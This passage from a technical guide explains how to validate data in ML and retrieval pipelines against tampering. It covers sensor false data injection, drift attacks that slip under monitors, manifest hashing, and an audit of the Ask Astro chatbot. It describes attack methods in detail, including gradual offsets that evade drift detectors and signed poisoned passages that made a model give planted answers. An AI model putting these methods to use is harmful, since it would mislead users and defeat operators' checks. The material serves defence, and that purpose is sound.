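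Real meters are never exact, so the check has to allow for ordinary error. A residual measures how far the readings are from the nearest physically possible set. If each of the three meters has a typical error of σ, the residual is:

r = (a − b − c)² / (3σ²)

With σ at 2 litres per second, the readings 100, 60 and 40 give r = 0. If the attacker raises the first to 110, r becomes 100/12, or about 8.3. This sets off an alarm with a threshold of 3.84, which r would exceed only 5% of the time from random errors alone. But if the attacker also raises the second reading to 70, r is 0 again because 110 = 70 + 40.

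This is the most difficult form of false data injection, and a lower threshold would not catch it. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) analyse the same problem in electricity grids and show that it affects residual-based detectors in general, because they measure only how far the readings are from a physically possible state. The attacker does not need to know the details of the particular grid. Xiao and Weng constructed consistent false readings for simulated grids from past measurements and the general form of the power-flow equations.

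Such attacks need good data. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) treats a similar attack as a worst case because it assumes the attacker has plenty of normal historical readings. The attack would be weaker if the attacker had inaccurate records or access to only some of the meters. The water company therefore has a reason to restrict who can read its old sensor data, as well as who can change new readings.

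Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, measured how much a physical law helps in checking sensor readings. The law is that people who enter a junction must also leave it, apart from those who use a nearby building, station or car park. The study used six years of data from Melbourne's pedestrian counters and a model that estimates how many people walk along each street. Its alarm score combines how far the counts differ from the model's forecast with how badly the estimated flows break the law.

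The simulated attacker knew the whole model and looked for the false counts that would distort its estimates most. Adding the conservation rule reduced the worst-case distortion by 54% when one counter was compromised, but by only 19% when a third of them were. When the researchers replaced the street map with a graph based on distance alone, the benefit fell to 9%, so most of the benefit came from the rule rather than from comparing nearby counters.

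In the better case, the attacker could still cause almost half the original distortion. However, the city was a hard test because only 1.18% of its walkable street segments had a counter. Water and power networks usually have more overlapping measurements, so these percentages may not apply to them.

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues set the alarm threshold from past scores instead of by hand. With 999 scores from a period without attacks and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. This limits false alarms to 1% only if future attack-free scores resemble those in the sample, so the researchers keep adjusting the threshold as the seasons change. The method also assumes that nobody tampered with the sample, which they acknowledge an operator can't verify.

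### Gradual drift, abrupt attacks and patient attackers

The NSA and its partners offer a rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. They reason that attackers often want to affect a model quickly and significantly, but the agencies give no figures for how often this is true.

The rule is useful against attackers who don't have time to change values gradually, such as a fraudster who has access to a feature store for one hour and needs a payment approved in that time. It also helps staff decide whom to call first. If readings jump at the moment of a software update, the engineers who installed it should investigate first, but if nothing in the change log explains the jump, the security team should.

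But most abrupt changes could still have causes other than attacks. Suppose the water company sees 40 abrupt changes in a year, 38 from updates and replaced sensors and two from attacks. Even if every attack causes an abrupt change, an abrupt change has only a 5% chance of coming from an attack.

A patient attacker can defeat the rule that separates gradual changes from abrupt ones. Suppose a bearing wears out over 90 days and its true vibration rises steadily from 4.0 to 7.6 mm per second. An attacker who controls the site's computer, including its MAC key, subtracts 0.04 from the reading on the first day, 0.08 on the second, and so on. The reported value stays at 4.0, so the operator sees no change to classify.

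An attacker can also get past a test on the whole dataset by changing the data in small steps. Google Cloud's *Monitor features* describes a monitor that compares each snapshot with the previous one. If an attacker shifts the phone app's share of payments by 0.05 a week, the share will have moved by 0.4 after eight weeks, but each weekly change will be well below the default threshold of 0.3. A comparison with the original training data would raise an alert in the seventh week at that threshold, or in the third week at Amazon's threshold of 0.1.

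If the baseline is fixed, genuine drift will eventually set off the same alarm as an attack. The agencies recommend regular retraining on the latest data to deal with drift. If the operator also rebuilds the baseline from that data, the test will treat the attacker's changes as normal. Keeping the older baselines and comparing new data with them as well would show how far the data has moved in total.

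Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, present an algorithm that compares each new state of a system with a weighted average of recent ones. They prove that it misses few attacks, but only if the attacker exceeds a certain minimum strength. A patient attacker can try to stay below that minimum.

The operator is more likely to detect the attack with a measurement that the attacker cannot alter. After 30 days of the attack on the pump, a technician with a hand-held meter would measure 5.2 on a bearing that the system reports at 4.0.

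## How is validation built into a production pipeline?

Each check covers only some points in the pipeline and some attackers, so an operator has to combine several and decide who runs each one. For example, a technician with a hand-held meter can expose a month of false vibration readings, but won't notice a service record altered an hour before a prediction.

### Six places to check

| Place | Check | Whom it stops | Cost | Owner |
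|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Allow-list of publishers; a second editor approves changes | Most outside authors; an authorised writer acting alone | Editors' time, but no delay to answers | Content team |
| Ingestion | Publisher's signature; scan for hidden text; tests of the parsing code | Outside authors who exploit the parser; store attackers who alter pages in transit | One run for each new or edited page | Data engineers |
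| Write to the store | Recompute the embedding, sign it with the text, update the manifest | Authorised writers who supply steered embeddings | Minutes to hours for a whole collection, then only for edits | Platform team, with the key held by security staff |
| Background audit | Compare the whole store with the manifest and with the sources | Store attackers who hide or delete chunks; outside authors who delete a post after ingestion | Spare computing time, and a delay until the next audit | Security staff |
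| Read | Hash each passage and compare it with the manifest | Store attackers who alter or add text | Well under a millisecond | Serving team |
| Log | Record which passages and versions each answer used | Nobody, but it helps to trace all three attackers afterwards | Under a millisecond and a few kilobytes per answer | Security staff |

The last column matters because an authorised writer can defeat any check controlled by the same account. If the team that writes chunks also holds the signing key and can edit the log, an attacker needs to steal only one account. Even a two-person team can separate these powers by giving one person access to the store and the other access to the key and the log.

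The water company can validate its pump model's data at the same six places. The sensor authenticates each reading at the source, and the ingestion software checks the message counter and the schema. The averaging program signs each feature when writing it. A background job recomputes a sample of features from the raw readings, and the hand-held meter tests the sensor itself. At prediction time, the serving system checks each feature's signature and age, then logs the row the model received.

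### The time between ingestion and use

GOV.UK Chat's queue delivers a page when an editor publishes or changes it. A page that nobody edits for a year is therefore ingested once, and a check at ingestion shows only that the page was intact that day. If an attacker with write access to the store changes $16,600 to $18,600 the next day, no ingestion check will run on that page for almost a year.

Regular audits shorten this period. If the assistant uses the tax chunk 2,000 times a day and an audit runs every night, a change made at a random time lasts 12 hours on average and affects about 1,000 answers. An hourly audit would reduce that to about 42. But an attacker who knows the schedule can restore the correct figure just before each audit and change it again afterwards, so the operator should vary the times. Checking every read would catch altered text even between audits.

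Checks made when data is read can't replace the earlier ones, because they accept any text the publisher signed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis showed this with 30 questions that a small model on a Raspberry Pi had answered correctly. They added 150 false passages to the 950 genuine ones and signed the result with the publisher's current key. Every signature, hash and version check passed. The model then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave another wrong answer to one.

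A relevance threshold of 0.50 didn't help, since the planted passages scored 0.80 on average. Two further checks tested whether the retrieved passages supported the answer, but they stopped only one of the 14 planted answers because the planted passages did support them. The attack was heavy, with five planted passages per question, and the experiment does not show how few would have been enough.

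Somebody therefore has to review content before signing it, and software can do only part of the review. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also tried a small language model for finding edits that silently change a fact. It scored 0.18 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because it tended to treat a near-copy with one changed fact as agreeing with the original. A detector for near-duplicate edits scored 0.998, but an attacker could defeat it by rewording the whole passage.

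### Verification on reading

The check on reading needs only a few lines:

```
function passages_for(question):
    m = newest_manifest()         # signature and version already checked
    if m.expired(): return WITHHOLD
    accepted = []
    for id in rerank(question, search(question)):
        chunk = store.fetch(id)   # fetch once and keep this copy
        ok = (hash(standard_form(chunk)) == m.hash_for(id))
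        log(question, id, m.version, ok)
        if ok: accepted.append(chunk)
        else:  handle_failure(id)
    return accepted
```

Each chunk's hash covers its text, heading, address, version and stored embedding. A chunk an attacker adds also fails validation, because the manifest has no hash for it.

The check runs after search and reranking because someone could change a chunk at any hand-over before it reaches the prompt. With the order shown here, an outside ranking service like Ask Astro's supplies only identifiers, and the serving system fetches the text itself.

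The manifest for GOV.UK Chat's 700,000 chunks would contain about 22 megabytes of hashes. A server can keep these in memory, so it needs no Merkle proofs. Hashing a few short passages takes very little time.

Like a Merkle proof, this function verifies only what the search returns. If an attacker who can modify the store hides a chunk by changing its embedding, only the background audit will detect it.

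### What each answer used

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis list what a system can record for each question: the version of the collection and whether it passed verification, the search scores, the result of each later check, and the passage cited in the answer.

Recording this takes little time or storage. *CascadeLedger* (2026) reports a median of 0.24 milliseconds and 1,168 bytes per request for a similar recorder, though for chains of language models rather than retrieval. At that size, a system giving a million answers daily would produce about 1.2 gigabytes of records a day, excluding the passages.

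The software can include in each log entry a hash of the previous entry, so that later changes to the log are detectable. The logging library in *AuditWeave* (2026) wrote about 44,600 such entries a second on one processor core, so 5 million would take less than two minutes. Somebody outside the system should keep a copy of the latest hash, because an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute all its hashes.

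The EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep records. According to Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, an amendment has now postponed the start dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as the European Commission had proposed.

A log of retrieved passages doesn't show which of them influenced the answer, and the model's own citations are not a reliable guide. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) measures influence by removing one passage at a time and regenerating the answer. In its worked example, the citations looked correct, but one cited passage had little influence and seven uncited ones changed the output. This is weak evidence, because the example covers a single question and the method counts rewording as influence. The method also sets its threshold at or above the median score, so roughly half the passages will usually count as influential. With ten passages, the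 test needs 11 runs of the model, so it is practical for disputed answers but not for every answer.

Another option is to limit the text the model can use. *EvidenT* (2026) has a language model extract the relevant passages, which software matches to the source by comparing short sequences of words. A second run writes the answer from those passages alone. The whole process took about 12 seconds per question, compared with 10 for ordinary RAG.

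Other tools help after a user reports a false answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that retrieves the top passages for the question and identifies those responsible for the false answer. The system repeats this until no poisoned passage is left among the top results, because removing one can let another take its place. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces the answer to particular characters, which could direct an investigator to "$18,600" on an otherwise correct page.

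### The Ask Astro audit

In 2024, Trail of Bits published an audit of the chatbot Ask Astro with four findings. The chatbot's developers had released it as a reference design for others to copy, so other systems may have the same faults.

| Finding | Severity | Fix reported | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted threads stay in the database | High | None | Background comparison with the source |
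| Comments can forge whole discussion threads | Low | Yes, in Ask Astro | Attack tests of the parser at ingestion |
| A crafted question can read a second collection | Medium | Yes, in the Weaviate database's Python client | Probably the manifest check on reading |
| A crafted question can trigger excessive output | Low | None | None of the six |

The most serious finding is an attack in which somebody posts a discussion just before ingestion and deletes it just after. The check on reading would pass, because the stored copy is exactly what the software ingested. A nightly job that looked up each stored thread on the forum would detect the deletion within a day. A rule at the source that held back new threads for a few days would have kept the discussion out. Ask Astro had almost no filter at the source. It skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or less, but otherwise gave community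 comments the same authority as official documentation.

Trail of Bits recommends an automated process that promptly applies every deletion and update to the database. It adds that this isn't enough, because forum moderators may have different goals from the chatbot's developers. People should therefore also keep reviewing the database, and the system should log their actions in its provenance records.

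The ingestion code joined author names and comments into one text, so a commenter could forge a thread by typing a false name. If the text had been signed after that step, a forged thread would have carried a valid signature. Trail of Bits advises testing every parsing step with a mix of real data, unusual cases and simulated attacks. A test with one forged thread would have exposed this bug. The code could also have kept the author's name from GitHub's interface in a separate field that commenters can't change.

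The third finding was that the Weaviate client mishandled some combinations of backslashes and quotation marks, so an attacker could write a question that added instructions to the database query. These instructions couldn't change any data, but if a company kept public and internal documents in the same database, they could have made its public chatbot reveal the internal ones. The check on reading would probably have prevented this too, because the public chatbot's manifest would not list internal documents.

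The fourth issue is that an attacker could make the model that rewords questions produce a huge amount of text and run up the bill. This attack leaves the data intact, so the remedy is to limit output and requests. Astronomer, the company the chatbot serves, told the auditors that it already limits requests in production.

### False alarms

A service that makes 5 million reads a day and wrongly rejects 0.01% of them will block 500 intact passages daily:

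5,000,000 × 0.0001 = 500

If each answer uses five passages, that affects up to 500 of a million answers, or 0.05%. The burden on staff is heavier, because investigating every alarm at five minutes each would take almost 42 hours a day.

False rejections usually have an ordinary cause, such as two programs formatting the same text differently or a manifest that hasn't been updated since an edit. Hash functions don't produce them at random. With 700,000 chunks and 5 million reads a day, each chunk is read about seven times a day on average. If editors change 1,000 chunks a day and the manifest lags by 100 minutes, about 500 reads a day will hit a chunk whose new hash is not yet listed. Cutting the lag to one minute reduces that to about five.

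Grouping the alarms by chunk also helps to separate mistakes from attacks. The slow manifest causes one or two failures on each of several hundred recently edited chunks, and the failures stop when the manifest catches up. If an attacker alters the popular tax chunk, that one chunk fails 2,000 times a day and keeps failing.

### What to do when a check fails

| Response | What the taxpayer receives | Main risk |
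|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | A refusal and a link to the official page | An attacker can silence the assistant by corrupting chunks |
| Drop the passage | An answer from the remaining passages | A worse passage may take its place |
| Use the last good version | An answer from a backup copy | The copy may be out of date |
| Answer with a warning | The answer and a notice | The taxpayer can't judge the figure and may ignore the notice |

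Dropping the passage can produce the result the attacker wants. If the serving system silently discards the altered 2027 chunk, the 2026 chunk may take its place, and the assistant will then answer $16,100 from an intact, properly signed text.

For the tax assistant, a sensible first step is to look for a backup copy whose hash matches the current manifest. That copy is the same version, so the taxpayer loses nothing. If no backup matches, the assistant should block answers that depend on the failed passage, and drop the passage only when other passages fully answer the question. A warning suits office staff who can check the source themselves. Ordinary software should add the warning, because a model may leave it out.

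The priorities are different for the pump model. If a feature fails its check, the water company can withhold the prediction and send a technician, though the visit may prove unnecessary. NIST's outline for predictive AI proposes a control on fail-safe procedures but so far gives only its title, so the operator still has to choose how to respond to a failed check.

Embeddings allow a gentler policy because the operator can recompute a wrong one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU*, used a low-cost chip that returned identical embeddings every time, whatever the batch size. A device with this chip can search using only the embeddings it has computed itself and compare them bit for bit with the publisher's, provided the publisher used the same tested device and settings. They advise operators to investigate any mismatch as an integrity event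 rather than set a tolerance for it. The device can keep answering queries during the investigation.

### A bad batch at Cloudflare

An outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other websites, shows the risk of not choosing a failure policy in advance. According to Cloudflare (2025), it uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a bot. The model depends on a file of features that a database query regenerates every five minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows, and the file doubled in size.

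The software had a limit of 200 features, and the new file exceeded it. The newer of the software's two versions crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real people. At first, only part of the database had received the change, so good and bad files alternated and the service repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers initially suspected an attack.

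The first errors reached customers at 11:28. At 13:37 the team began focusing on restoring an earlier file, and at 14:30 it had a correct one in place worldwide. The last affected services recovered at 17:06.

A simple test of the file's size or a search for duplicate rows could have stopped it before distribution. A signature would not have helped, because Cloudflare's own software had generated the file. Cloudflare has since decided to check the files it generates as strictly as it would files from users.

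Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) sets out a new failure policy. The software first falls back to the last known good data, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is none, each product either continues with reduced functions or stops, depending on which does less harm. The bot model continues, because letting some bots through is better than taking customers' websites offline. Continuing would be worse for a tax assistant, which would give people unverified figures.

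Cloudflare now also releases such data gradually, with automatic monitoring that reverses a release when it detects a problem. This works well for crashes, but an assistant that wrongly answers $18,600 still appears to be running normally. An operator who releases documents in stages should therefore also test each new version with questions whose answers are known.

### Edits, new indexes and new keys

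The operator can avoid most false alarms from legitimate edits by making changes in the right order. The software writes the new chunk beside the old one, publishes a manifest that lists the new chunk, and deletes the old chunk only after every server has received that manifest. Servers use the old version until they receive the manifest, so a correction reaches the public only as fast as the manifest reaches the servers.

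Changing the embedding model or the way the software splits pages alters every record at once. The operator can build a complete second index, audit it, and then switch the search, the manifest and the question-embedding model at the same time. Keeping the old index for a while lets the operator switch back.

When keys are rotated, servers must receive the new public key before the publisher signs anything with the new private key, and the operator removes the old key last. If the publisher signs too early, servers will reject the new manifest, and once the previous one expires, all 5 million reads a day will fail. If a key is stolen, the operator cannot wait for this overlap and immediately revokes the old key, then uses the new one to sign a version that the transparency log recorded before the theft.

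To recover from a bad batch of documents, the operator first stops ingestion so that the pipeline doesn't bring the same batch back. The operator then finds the last good manifest and reissues its contents with a new version number and signature, because servers reject any version number that isn't higher than the previous one. Staff must then repeat the legitimate edits and deletions made since the good version, and use the answer log to find the people who received false answers.

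### Deletion that reaches the index

When a publisher withdraws a page, the operator has to remove it from the search index, the disk and backups. Some services require a separate step to remove it from the search index. If the operator only deletes the file from the storage folder, its text stays searchable until they start a synchronisation. AWS's *DeleteKnowledgeBaseDocuments* describes a call that deletes documents and updates the connected knowledge base.

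Deletion from search results has worked reliably in tests. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (*Ghost Echoes*, 2026) deleted records from five vector databases in 270 trials, then repeated a search that had ranked each record first. None of the deleted records appeared in the top 40 results, although they waited two to five seconds before searching the cloud services. Operators can run the same test after every important deletion.

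Mukkuzhi and colleagues also argue that a deleted record continues to influence searches, but their comparison doesn't show this. Deleting the top result shifted the average of the top five more than deleting a similar record from outside the five did. This would happen without any lasting influence, because deleting one of the five always brings in a replacement, while deleting a record outside them normally changes nothing.

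Users have reported failures in live services. In the forum thread *Vector Store file delete is not removing the file from vector store*, OpenAI customers describe files that, starting on 7 May, remained in their vector stores for days after deletion calls. Another thread, *File_search returns results from deleted files*, is about searches that still return text from deleted files. These are individual complaints and don't show how common the problem was.

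The data often survives on disk even when deletion works as designed. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 embeddings from a ChromaDB database and recovered all of them from its index file. This is mainly a privacy risk, since they could reconstruct some of the original text from such embeddings. It also matters for integrity, because an operator who restores an old backup may bring back a page that its publisher withdrew for being wrong. The check on reading protects against this if the current manifest no longer lists the page.

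### What vendors offer

Operators who want these checks mostly have to build them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of AWS Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI as of 22 May 2026. All four can return sources or citations with retrieved text, but none provides cryptographic provenance for the collection the text comes from. The model generates the citations, and an attacker could alter the logs without leaving evidence. Vendors may have added features since then.

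According to Ansari, Anthropic and Google already sign the intermediate reasoning that their models produce, so their servers can detect changes when a customer's software sends it back. They don't sign retrieved documents.

Wanger's survey of seven vector stores had a similar result, as none had a built-in integrity check for embeddings. But both surveys cover products, so neither measures how many operators write their own checks.

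Some services let operators attach custom metadata to stored files, which can hold a hash or signature. According to OpenAI's documentation, each vector-store search result can include up to 16 custom attributes, with text values of up to 512 characters. In hexadecimal, a SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters and an Ed25519 signature takes 128, so either fits. A signature is safer, since an attacker who replaces the file could probably replace a bare hash too. However, the search returns chunks of a file, and a signature over the whole file would not match them. The operator would have to upload each chunk as a separate file or keep the chunk hashes in a manifest elsewhere.
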